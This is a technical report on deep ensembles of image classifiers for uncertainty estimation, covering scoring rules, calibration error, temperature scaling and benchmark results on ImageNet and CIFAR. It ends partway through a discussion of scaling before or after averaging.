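# Deep ensembles for uncertainty estimation in image classification: what they achieve and what training them costs

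## What is a deep ensemble, and how are its probabilities scored?

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks that have the same design but start training from different random weights. Each network, called a "member", produces a list of class probabilities for an image, and the ensemble's answer is the average of those lists. Researchers use deep ensembles mainly for uncertainty estimation, which aims to give each prediction a probability that users can rely on. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) set out the method in its present form. Most later papers date it to 2017, the year of its conference version.

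In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey of the field, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) still call the deep ensemble the "de facto gold standard", but they caution that its lead narrows once the individual networks' probabilities are well calibrated. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested a substitute that needs less computation, using a deep ensemble as the reference method, and the deep ensemble performed better. The drawback is that training five networks takes five times as much computation as training one.

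### From an image to class probabilities

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and computes one number for each class it can choose from, such as cat, dog or lorry. These raw outputs, known as logits, can be of any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Here z_k is the logit for class k and K is the number of classes. The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

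The softmax formula does not guarantee that a network's confidence equals the chance that its prediction is right. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) warned against reading confidence this way in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. They sketched a two-class problem in which a point far from all the training data still gets a probability of 1 for one of the classes. Confidence can also be too high on ordinary test images. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that a 110-layer network's average confidence was well above its accuracy on a standard set of small photographs. Part of their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by raising its confidence. Later designs may have less of this problem. Gillis and Trappenberg cite *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural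 Networks* (2021), which covers newer model families, for the view that modern networks are often better calibrated than older ones.

If a network is 95% confident in the wrong class, the person or machine relying on it has no reason to check. A wrong answer at 40% confidence does less damage because the low figure can prompt a check. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when deciding whether to brake if its detection network cannot confidently predict whether there is an obstacle ahead. Similarly, a diagnostic system should pass doubtful cases to a doctor. Both systems depend on the network's confidence being low when it is likely to be wrong.

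### The recipe

The procedure of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues for classification has four steps.

1. Choose as the training loss a proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest when the network outputs the true probabilities. The usual cross-entropy loss already qualifies, so ordinary training code needs no change.
2. Set up M networks of the same design and give each its own random initial weights.
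3. Train every network on the entire training set, shuffling the images separately for each. The networks exchange nothing during training, so they can run at the same time on different machines.
4. To classify a new image x, pass it through all M networks and average their probabilities, class by class:

p(y | x) = (1/M) × [p_1(y | x) + … + p_M(y | x)]

The recommended default was five members (M = 5). The ensemble averages its members' softmax probabilities, not their logits, and gives each member equal weight.

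The original recipe also included adversarial training as an option. This shifts every pixel of each training image slightly in whichever direction raises the loss, then trains the network on both the original and the altered image. The suggested shift was 1% of the pixel range, or 2.55 on a scale from 0 to 255. On handwritten digits, adversarial training helped at every ensemble size. On photographs of house numbers, it helped a single network slightly, and the benefit faded as members were added. It has not become part of the standard method. For example, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) left it out of their large comparison in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* and trained on clean images with simple augmentation.

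Giving every network the full training set was a deliberate choice. Older ensemble methods, especially those built from decision trees, often train each member on a bootstrap sample, which consists of N random draws, with replacement, from a training set of N items. A given item has a probability of 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N of being drawn at least once, which approaches 0.632 for large N, so each network would train on only about 63% of the distinct images. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues observed that bootstrap sampling made their results worse. Deep networks generally do better with more data, and random initial weights and shuffling already made the members different enough. However, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, cite other researchers who recommend bootstrap samples because they make the members disagree more.

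Heiss and colleagues also point out that averaging hides disagreement between members. If an ensemble gives equal probability to every class, each member may have been undecided, or each may have been sure of a different class. They compare the first case to several doctors who all say they cannot make a diagnosis, and the second to several doctors who make contradictory diagnoses. The averaged probabilities are the same in both cases, so only the members' separate outputs can distinguish them. The scores below use only the average.

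### The alternatives in 2017

When deep ensembles were proposed, the leading approach to uncertainty was the Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. The training data turn a prior distribution into a posterior, and the network predicts by averaging over all the weight settings that the posterior allows. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a network of useful size, so practitioners approximate it. One common method, variational inference, replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution. According to Gal and Ghahramani, this doubles the number of parameters for a network of the same size and lengthens training.

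Gal and Ghahramani's own method, Monte Carlo dropout, takes much less computation and needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step to prevent overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani left it on after training, passed the same input through the network many times with different units switched off, and averaged the outputs. They showed that this is a form of approximate Bayesian inference. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues noted that dropout can also be seen as an ensemble whose members share their weights, which was part of their reason for trying a plain ensemble of separate networks. In their experiments, the plain ensemble performed as well as Monte Carlo dropout or better.

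### The image benchmarks

Most of the evidence on deep ensembles comes from three public collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 classes, and CIFAR-100 holds the same number of images at the same size in 100 classes. Guo and colleagues divide each into 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for tuning and 10,000 for testing. The version of ImageNet that most papers use, from 2012, has about 1.3 million training images of natural scenes in 1,000 classes, plus 50,000 more that Guo and colleagues split evenly between tuning and testing. The most detailed experiments tend to use CIFAR because its networks need little enough computation to be trained dozens of times.

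### Accuracy, negative log-likelihood and the Brier score

A test image comes with a correct label but no correct probability, so researchers can't directly mark a predicted probability right or wrong. Instead, they compare many predictions with many labels. In the formulas below, n is the number of test images, x_i is an image, and y_i is its correct label.

Accuracy is the simplest measure:

accuracy = (number of images whose most probable class is y_i) / n

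It ignores the confidence altogether. A correct prediction counts the same at 51% as at 99%.

Negative log-likelihood, or NLL, takes the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label and averages minus its natural logarithm:

NLL = −(1/n) × Σ_i ln p(y_i | x_i)

A lower negative log-likelihood is better, and the unit is the nat. Some papers, including Guo and colleagues, write the sum without dividing by n, and others report the log-likelihood, which has the opposite sign. A probability of 1 for the correct label gives a score of 0, 0.5 gives 0.693 nats, and 0.01 gives 4.605. A classifier that spreads its probability evenly over K classes scores ln K, which is 2.303 for CIFAR-10 and 6.908 for ImageNet. The score has no upper limit, so a few very confident mistakes can dominate the average. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, list this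 emphasis on extreme probabilities as the measure's main drawback.

The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, with the correct answer written as 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ_i Σ_k (p(k | x_i) − t_ik)²

Here t_ik is 1 if k is the correct label of image i and 0 otherwise. The score runs from 0 to 2, so the penalty for any single mistake is at most 2. Several papers, including Lakshminarayanan et al., Ovadia et al. and Ashukha et al., also divide the score by the number of classes. On ImageNet, this makes the score a thousand times smaller. The single network in the original paper has a Brier score of 0.000317 with the division and 0.317 without it.

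To see how these scores apply to an ensemble, suppose there are two classes and two networks, which assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the correct label.

| | Probability of the correct label | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.02 |
| Network B | 0.3 | 1.204 | 0.98 |
| Mean of the two networks' scores | – | 0.655 | 0.50 |
| Ensemble of A and B | 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.32 |

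The ensemble's NLL is 0.144 nats lower than the mean of its members' NLLs, and its Brier score is also lower than the members' mean. The ensemble chooses the right class where network B alone would have chosen the wrong one, but it does not score better than network A on this image. Because the logarithm is concave, averaging the probabilities never gives a worse NLL than the members' mean, but nothing more is guaranteed. In practice, nobody knows in advance which network will do better on a given image.

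NLL and the Brier score both reflect accuracy as well as calibration, which is how closely the classifier's probabilities match how often it is right. Ashukha and colleagues found a correlation above 0.86 between log-likelihood and accuracy across the models they tested. A lower NLL may therefore mostly reflect higher accuracy.

### Proper scoring rules and calibration

NLL and the Brier score are both strictly proper scoring rules, which makes them safe to optimise. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true distribution of outcomes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. For example, suppose an image is so blurred that 70% of images like it show a cat and 30% show a dog. A classifier that reports 0.7 for cat has an expected NLL of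 0.611, the lowest possible. If it reports 0.9, the expected NLL rises to 0.765, because the lower loss when the label is cat does not make up for the higher loss when it is dog. Reporting 0.5 gives 0.693.

Calibration is a narrower idea. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its success rate: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Guo and colleagues write the condition as

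P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

No finite test set can verify this for every possible p, so the usual measure, expected calibration error or ECE, sorts the predictions into B groups, or bins, of similar confidence. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width. In each bin one takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and then averages the gaps in proportion to the number of predictions in each bin:

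ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the other 40 have an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, or 7%.

ECE is easy to understand, and almost all papers on ensembles report it. But it is not a proper scoring rule, and a classifier that ignores the image can get a perfect score. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that gives each class a probability of 0.1 for every image is right one time in ten, which matches its confidence, so its ECE is zero. Ovadia and colleagues make the general point that always returning the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. The classifier's poor NLL (2.303) and Brier score (0.90) reflect this. Weather forecasters have long known of a similar problem. A forecast that only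 repeats the historical record for the date is "calibrated by construction", as Gneiting and Raftery put it, but it lacks sharpness, their word for how concentrated a forecast is. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) explains that the expected value of a proper score splits into a calibration error and a second term, refinement. The classifier that ignores the image does badly on refinement.

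ECE can even be lower for the worthless classifier than for a perfect one. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example with two outcomes in which the true probabilities vary between one third and two thirds. A predictor that always outputs 0.5 has an ECE that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. A predictor that reports each true probability exactly has an ECE of at least one third, because almost every prediction is a different number, and the observed frequency for a number that occurs once can only be 0 or 1. Binning makes the result less extreme, but the paper shows that the constant predictor still has an advantage under binned versions of ECE.

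The value of ECE depends on the choice of bins, and the standard version checks only the most probable class. Ashukha and colleagues add that ECE is a biased estimate of the true calibration error and that the bias can differ between models, which makes small differences between methods hard to interpret. ECE is always best read alongside NLL or the Brier score.

### Temperature scaling

Much of a network's overconfidence turns out to be easy to remove. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a single positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

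p_k(T) = exp(z_k / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, and a temperature below 1 pushes them apart. With T = 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example give probabilities of 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186 instead of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Changing the temperature does not change accuracy because the order of the classes stays the same.

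To find T, one computes the logits once for labelled images not used in training, then searches for the temperature that gives the lowest NLL on those images. ECE is unsuitable for this search because, when the classes are equally common, an infinite temperature minimises it by making all the probabilities equal. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that the NLL is a convex function of 1/T and has a single lowest point as long as the network misclassifies at least one of the held-out images. If it classifies them all correctly, the search drives T towards zero and the confidence towards 100%. This can happen when the held-out set is very small. Otherwise the fit takes a fraction of a second. In tests by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet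 from 5.48% to 1.86%.

An ensemble has no single set of logits to divide by a temperature T, but Mattei and Loureiro show that raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1 has the same effect. One can therefore average the members' probabilities first and then fit one temperature to the average, which Heiss and colleagues call pool-then-calibrate. The reverse order, calibrate-then-pool, scales each member before averaging. Only pool-then-calibrate is certain to leave the ensemble's predicted classes unchanged.

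Comparing two methods by NLL is unfair if one scores lower only because its temperature happens to suit the test images better, since fitting one number would close the gap. Ashukha and colleagues found cases on ImageNet where temperature scaling changed the ranking. Averaging a deep ensemble's predictions over several altered copies of each test image worsened its log-likelihood before temperature scaling but improved it afterwards. They concluded that researchers should compare log-likelihoods only at each method's best temperature, and named this measure the calibrated log-likelihood. Since CIFAR has no official held-out set for fitting the temperature, they split the test images at random into two halves, fitted T on one half and measured on the other, then swapped the halves. They averaged the results over five random splits.

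## How much do deep ensembles improve log-likelihood on image benchmarks?

On ImageNet, an ensemble of five networks has a negative log-likelihood 0.11 to 0.15 nats lower than a single network of the same design, a reduction of 12% to 16%. Ten networks lower it by 0.13 to 0.17 nats. On the small CIFAR photographs, ten networks lower it by a quarter to a third. These figures come from experiments published between 2017 and 2020 on older designs, and the gain may be different for newer networks.

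### The first ImageNet results

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested ensembles of up to ten Inception networks, then a standard convolutional design, on ImageNet. They left out Monte Carlo dropout and adversarial training on this dataset to save computation, so the experiment measures only the effect of adding networks. The top-1 error in the table is the share of images for which the most probable class is wrong.

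| Networks (M) | NLL | Gain from the last network added | 0.772 + 0.187/M | Top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.959 | – | 0.959 | 22.2% |
| 2 | 0.867 | 0.092 | 0.866 | 20.5% |
| 3 | 0.836 | 0.031 | 0.834 | 19.7% |
| 4 | 0.818 | 0.018 | 0.819 | 19.3% |
| 5 | 0.809 | 0.009 | 0.809 | 19.1% |
| 6 | 0.803 | 0.006 | 0.803 | 19.0% |
| 7 | 0.797 | 0.006 | 0.799 | 18.9% |
| 8 | 0.794 | 0.003 | 0.795 | 18.8% |
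| 9 | 0.791 | 0.003 | 0.793 | 18.7% |
| 10 | 0.789 | 0.002 | 0.791 | 18.7% |

Ten networks improve log-likelihood by 0.170 nats over a single network, and more than half of that gain comes from adding the second. Five networks gain 0.150 nats, or 88% of the total, and the next five add only 0.020. Most of the improvement in the other measures also comes from the first five networks. The Brier score, not divided by the number of classes, falls from 0.317 to 0.280 with five networks and 0.275 with ten. The top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label is not among the five most probable classes, falls from 6.1% to 4.6% with five and 4.4% with ten.

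An NLL of 0.959 nats means the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct labels is 0.383. This mean rises to 0.445 with five networks and to 0.454 with ten.

The fourth column comes from a simple formula fitted to the published numbers and is not in the original paper. Its values are within 0.002 nats of every measured value. If the formula also held for larger ensembles, no ensemble of Inception networks would get below 0.772 nats, and five networks would provide four-fifths of the possible improvement from ensembling. The limit may be slightly lower, since the measured values for seven to ten networks are all a little below the formula's.

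Lakshminarayanan and colleagues did not report how much the results of this experiment would vary with another ten networks. They also did not apply temperature scaling, which fits one number and might have given a single network some of the gain.

### Why the temperature has to be right first

Without temperature scaling, log-likelihoods can rank methods misleadingly, as Ashukha and colleagues warned. Suppose that, on a two-class problem, classifier A is right 90% of the time but always has a confidence of 0.999, while classifier B is right 85% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.85. The average log-likelihood is about −0.69 for A and −0.42 for B, so B ranks higher. Temperature scaling would lower A's confidence to 0.9 and raise its log-likelihood to about −0.33, while leaving B unchanged, so A would then rank higher.

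| | Accuracy | NLL as trained | NLL at the best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 90% | 0.692 | 0.325 |
| Classifier B | 85% | 0.423 | 0.423 |

As trained, A scores far worse than B because each of its mistakes adds 6.9 nats to its total loss. A temperature of about 3.1 lowers A's confidence to 0.90, and A then scores clearly better than B. B's confidence already matches its accuracy, so changing the temperature can't improve its score.

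Temperature scaling can change how methods rank. Ashukha and colleagues tested four network designs, and with two of them, deep ensembles ranked first on CIFAR-100 only after scaling. On CIFAR-10, scaling removed much of the apparent advantage of several Bayesian methods. With three of the four designs, a single ordinary network came close to Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and the Laplace approximation, which fits a bell-shaped distribution around a trained network's weights.

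Whether altering the test images worsens the NLL on ImageNet also depends on ensemble size. Giving each network its own randomly cropped and flipped copy of the image, instead of the same central crop, worsened the NLL of five networks from 0.823 to 0.855 at the best temperature. It improved the NLL of ten networks from 0.805 to 0.793, and that of fifty from 0.788 to 0.739. Ashukha and colleagues attribute the poor scores before temperature scaling to the random crops customary on ImageNet, which are severe enough to make an otherwise nearly optimal temperature unsuitable. Milder crops avoided the problem.

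The calibrated log-likelihood leaves out one practical benefit of ensembles, which is that they tend to have a better temperature than single networks before calibration. A user who never calibrates gets that benefit too. Ashukha and colleagues prefer to treat a network and its fitted temperature as one system. That seems the right comparison for anyone with labelled images to spare, because fitting one number is much easier than training four extra networks.

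### Results from more than a thousand networks

Ashukha and colleagues trained 1,024 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 128 for each combination of dataset and design (VGG16, ResNet110, ResNet164 or WideResNet). They also trained 50 ResNet50s on ImageNet. Every ensemble member had the same settings as an ordinary single network. The CIFAR networks trained for 300 or 400 passes through the data, longer than in earlier work, because the usual schedules had left them underfitted.

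The table gives the NLL at the best temperature for one network and for ensembles of ten.

| Dataset | Design | One network | Ten networks | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 0.223 | 0.148 | 34% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet110 | 0.150 | 0.112 | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet164 | 0.144 | 0.107 | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 0.125 | 0.095 | 24% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG16 | 1.092 | 0.794 | 27% |
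| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 0.797 | 0.595 | 25% |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 0.935 | 0.805 | 14% |

The gain therefore remains after temperature scaling on all three datasets. It is also much larger than the variation between training runs. On ImageNet, the log-likelihood of single ResNet50s varied by about 0.007 nats, while an ensemble of five was 0.112 nats better than a single network. Training five networks and keeping the best would achieve very little by comparison.

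Network architecture matters as much as ensembling. An ensemble of ten VGG16 networks has about the same log-likelihood on CIFAR-10 as one ResNet110, and a lower log-likelihood than one WideResNet. On CIFAR-100, it only matches one WideResNet.

Adding networks to an ensemble continues to lower the NLL, but slowly. On ImageNet, the NLL falls from 0.935 for one network to 0.823 for five, 0.805 for ten and 0.788 for fifty, so the last forty networks lower it by 0.017 nats. VGG16 on CIFAR-100 benefits more from large ensembles. Its NLL falls from 1.092 for one network to 0.840 for five, 0.794 for ten and 0.723 for a hundred, so five networks provide 68% of the gain from a hundred. They would provide 81% if the NLL were exactly linear in 1/M, where M is the number of networks, as it nearly is for Inception. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-100, a hundred networks lower the NLL from 0.847 to 0.594.

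Classification errors on CIFAR-10 show the same flattening:

| Design | 1 network | 5 networks | 10 networks | 100 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 5.95% | 4.79% | 4.57% | 4.39% |
| ResNet110 | 4.66% | 3.77% | 3.63% | 3.53% |
| ResNet164 | 4.53% | 3.51% | 3.50% | 3.34% |
| WideResNet | 3.65% | 3.11% | 3.01% | 2.83% |

Of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a single WideResNet misclassifies about 365, an ensemble of five misclassifies 311, and an ensemble of a hundred misclassifies 283. Each figure for a hundred networks comes from only one ensemble, because a pool of 128 networks is too small to form a second, separate one. The same applies to the fifty ResNet50s. The WideResNet results may also be somewhat pessimistic. On CIFAR-10, about 70 snapshots from one long training run matched a hundred separately trained WideResNets, and Ashukha and colleagues suspect that the separate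 networks would have benefited from longer training or a different learning-rate schedule.

On ImageNet, averaging five networks improves log-likelihood by 0.112 nats here, compared with 0.150 in the 2017 experiment. Temperature scaling is one likely reason for the smaller gain. Averaging tends to reduce overconfidence, which helps less when temperature scaling has already corrected the single network's overconfidence. But the two experiments also used different designs and training code, so the difference does not isolate the effect of temperature scaling.

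### How much of the gain is accuracy?

The correlation between log-likelihood and accuracy rose from above 0.86 to above 0.95 when Ashukha and colleagues used the best temperature for each method. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line relationship with accuracy accounts for at least 74% of the variation in log-likelihood before this temperature adjustment and at least 90% after it.

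Two classifiers with the same accuracy can have very different log-likelihoods if one is badly overconfident, but temperature scaling removes most of that difference. The calibrated log-likelihood then depends heavily on how often the classifier ranks the correct class first. Ranking classifiers by calibrated log-likelihood is therefore largely ranking them by accuracy, so improvements in both are not independent benefits.

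The remaining variation still matters because, when a classifier is wrong, the calibrated log-likelihood depends on how much probability it gave the correct class, which accuracy doesn't measure. The correct class might have been a close second with a probability of 0.3 or almost ruled out at 0.01. A single VGG16 network on CIFAR-10 has an error of 5.83% and a calibrated NLL of 0.223. Averaging ten samples from a Laplace approximation improves the probabilities enough to lower the NLL to 0.201, while the error barely changes, at 5.82%.

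Deep ensembles improve both accuracy and log-likelihood. An ensemble of ten VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10 reduces the error by 23% and the calibrated negative log-likelihood (NLL) by 34%. For WideResNet the reductions are 18% and 24%, and for ResNet50 on ImageNet they are 12% and 14%. The NLL falls by a larger percentage than the error in each case, although the two are close on ImageNet. Percentage reductions in different measures are only roughly comparable, so these figures don't show exactly how much of the NLL improvement comes from higher accuracy and how much from better probabilities.

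### The power law in ensemble size

The near-perfect fit of 0.772 + 0.187/M to the Inception results has a mathematical explanation, given in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues, 2020). For a single test image, the probability a network assigns to the correct class varies from one trained network to the next, with mean μ and variance σ². The average over M independent networks, p̄, has the same mean but variance σ²/M.

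The next step is to approximate the loss near μ by the first terms of its Taylor series:

−ln p̄ ≈ −ln μ − (p̄ − μ)/μ + (p̄ − μ)²/(2μ²)

Averaged over all the ensembles that one might have trained, the second term disappears, because p̄ is as likely to err upwards as downwards in the sense that its mean is exactly μ. The squared term becomes the variance of p̄, which gives

expected NLL ≈ −ln μ + σ²/(2μ²M)

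The error of this approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/M². The first term is the loss of an infinitely large ensemble. The second is the extra loss from using only M networks, and it is largest on images where the networks disagree strongly. Averaging over the test images gives the same form, c + b/M, with b positive.

Suppose half of all possible networks give the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.3. Then the mean μ is 0.6 and the variance σ² is 0.09. A single network has an expected NLL of 0.655, and an infinite ensemble has an NLL of 0.511. For five networks, the formula gives 0.511 + 0.125/5 = 0.536, and an exact calculation over all combinations of five networks gives 0.538.

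Lobacheva and colleagues fitted a slightly more general curve, called a power law, to real ensembles:

NLL(M) = c + b × M^a, with a below zero

Here c is the limit for a very large ensemble, b is the total gain over a single network, and a controls how quickly the ensemble approaches the limit. The derivation gives a = −1 for large M. They trained VGG16 and WideResNet networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with at least 64 VGG16s or 12 WideResNets at each width. The power law fitted closely from a single network upwards, even though the theory covers only large ensembles. The fitted exponent was consistently a little above −1, so the ensembles approached their limit somewhat more slowly than 1/M.

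The result comes with conditions:

- **Independent members of one design.** The derivation assumes that the correct-class probabilities are independent draws from one distribution. Separately trained networks with identical settings satisfy this, but snapshots from a single training run do not. The probabilities must also stay above some positive minimum, which softmax outputs do in practice.
- **Temperature before averaging.** The law is reliable for calibrate-then-pool. With pool-then-calibrate, adding networks can even raise the NLL at some fixed temperatures, and the calibrated NLL of small ensembles does not always follow a power law.
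- **A temperature that settles down.** At any one temperature the NLL follows a power law for large M. The best temperature changes with ensemble size, so the calibrated NLL follows the lowest of many such curves. For large ensembles a single temperature eventually gives the lowest curve.

Ashukha and colleagues fitted the temperature after averaging, so their results need not follow the law. A power law through their VGG16 values on CIFAR-100 for 1, 10 and 100 networks has an exponent of about −0.62, which was calculated for this report and appears in neither paper. The curve gives 0.844 for five networks, close to the measured 0.840. Because the exponent is well above −1, the VGG16 ensemble still improves noticeably after the tenth network.

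### What to expect from newer networks

The networks in these experiments use designs from the mid-2010s, and the training recipes were deliberately conventional. Ashukha and colleagues left out mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images, and stochastic weight averaging, which averages a network's weights over the last part of training. Both can improve a single network, which would change the baseline for an ensemble trained with them.

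The gain in nats should usually be smaller for a more accurate network. If most networks give the correct class a probability near 1, they have little room to disagree, so the formula's σ²/(2μ²) is small. The CIFAR-10 results fit this pattern. Ten networks gain 0.075 nats with VGG16, the weakest of the four designs, but only 0.030 with WideResNet, the strongest. The percentage gain falls less steeply, from 34% to 24%, and is about the same for the two ResNets in between as for WideResNet. The formula doesn't guarantee that the percentage will stay near a quarter for vision transformers or other later designs.

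Wider networks may also gain less. Lobacheva and colleagues found that b shrank as WideResNets became very wide, but could not determine why. The widest networks may have needed more careful regularisation, or their predictions may have been more alike.

Anyone with a new network design can estimate the gain from a large ensemble by training only a few networks. Lobacheva and colleagues trained six networks, measured the calibrated NLL of ensembles of one to four, and extended the fitted curve to larger sizes. The prediction error was between a hundredth and a tenth of the NLL. An error of a hundredth is small enough to help decide whether to train more networks, but an error of a tenth is too large. For an NLL of 0.7 nats, it would be 0.07 nats, as much as VGG16 gained on CIFAR-100 by going from ten networks to a hundred.

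The Inception results happen to be easy to extrapolate. If M is the number of networks, a curve of the form c + b/M through the values for one and four networks gives a negative log-likelihood of 0.790 nats for an ensemble of ten. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured 0.789.

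## How well calibrated are deep ensembles, on ordinary and on altered images?

Averaging several networks lowers confidence and usually raises accuracy, which improves calibration if the individual networks are overconfident and worsens it if they are already calibrated. On ordinary test images, fitting one temperature to the ensemble's output removes most of the calibration error, but a single network with its own temperature can have an equally low expected calibration error (ECE). Deep ensembles have a clearer advantage on blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged images, where temperature scaling alone works less well.

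### Why averaging lowers confidence

On any image, an ensemble's confidence is at most the average of its members' confidences. Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, based their analysis on this fact. Let k be the class that the ensemble predicts for image x. The ensemble's confidence is the mean of the members' probabilities for k, and no member's probability for k can exceed the probability of that member's own most probable class:

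(1/M) × Σ_m p_m(k | x) ≤ (1/M) × Σ_m max_j p_m(j | x)

If every member predicts the same class, the ensemble's confidence equals the members' mean confidence. Averaging therefore lowers confidence only on images where the members predict different classes. Suppose three networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the third gives "dog" 0.6. The ensemble predicts "cat" with a confidence of 0.667, while the members' mean confidence is 0.767. If the third network had given its 0.6 to "cat" instead, both figures would be 0.767.

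The effect of averaging on calibration depends on how confident the members were before averaging. In the next table, which uses invented numbers, averaging lowers mean confidence by 5 percentage points and raises accuracy from 80% to 84%.

| Members' mean confidence | Members' accuracy | Ensemble's mean confidence | Ensemble's accuracy | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 80% | 84% | 84% | Confidence matches accuracy |
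| 85% | 80% | 80% | 84% | Underconfident by 4 points |
| 80% | 80% | 75% | 84% | Underconfident by 9 points |

If the members are overconfident by 9 points, the ensemble's average confidence matches its accuracy. If they are overconfident by only 5 points, the ensemble is underconfident by 4. Members whose average confidence already matches their accuracy form the worst-calibrated ensemble of the three.

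Wu and Gales proved that if each member's average confidence equals its accuracy, and the same is true of the ensemble, then the ensemble cannot be more accurate than its members are on average. Ensembles usually are more accurate, so calibrated members normally form an underconfident ensemble.

If the members are calibrated on average, the ensemble's ECE is also at least as large as its gain in accuracy. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gained 3.1 percentage points on ImageNet by averaging five Inception networks, so calibrating each network first would have given an ensemble with an ECE of about 3.1% or more. On CIFAR-10, five WideResNets gained only 0.5 points in the experiments of Ashukha and colleagues, so the minimum ECE there is 0.5%.

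The theorem concerns averages over a whole test set. The bound need not hold within a narrow band of confidence, because the images in that band can differ between the members and the ensemble, and Wu and Gales leave the general case open. The problem also applies only to the predicted class. If each member's average probability for "cat" equals the share of cats in the test set, the ensemble's does too.

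Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, derived a formula that relates the loss of confidence to disagreement between members. It covers problems with two classes. Let Y be 1 if the image belongs to the first class and 0 otherwise, and let p be the predicted probability of that class. Their "deviation from calibration" score is

DC(p) = E[(Y − p)² − p(1 − p)]

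The first term is the classifier's actual squared error, and the second is the squared error it would have on average if its probabilities were correct. A positive score indicates overconfidence, a negative score indicates underconfidence, and a calibrated classifier scores 0. For an ensemble of M members with equal weights,

DC(ensemble) = mean of the members' DC − (1/M²) × Σ_i Σ_j E[(p_i − p_j)²]

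The double sum is positive unless all the members agree exactly, so averaging members that disagree moves the score towards underconfidence. The shift grows with their disagreement. For example, if one of two networks gives the first class a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.7, the ensemble's score is 0.02 below the members' mean.

### Temperature scaling before or after averaging

Temperature scaling can correct the ensemble's confidence, but only if the temperature is chosen to suit the ensemble as a whole rather than its individual members. Rahaman and Thiery tested this with residual networks trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images.

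| | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks, unscaled | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Ensemble of the unscaled networks | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each with its own temperature | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Ensemble of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 |
| Ensemble with one temperature after averaging | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 |

In the first two rows, averaging overconfident networks reduced the ECE from 9.8% to 5.9%, the result that gave deep ensembles their reputation for good calibration. Most of the remaining error is likely to be underconfidence. The single networks' average confidence was about 80.6%, and the ensemble's cannot be higher. Since the ensemble's accuracy was 78.4%, its average confidence could exceed its accuracy by at most about 2.2 points. This fits Rahaman and Thiery's remark that in all their experiments the ensemble's best temperature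 was below 1, which raises confidence.

Calibrating the networks separately reduced their own ECE to 2.1% but raised the ensemble's to 13.2%, which was worse than with no scaling. The theory predicts at least part of this error, because the scaled networks' average confidence was at most 72.9%, so an ensemble with an accuracy of 78.4% had to have an ECE of at least 5.5%.

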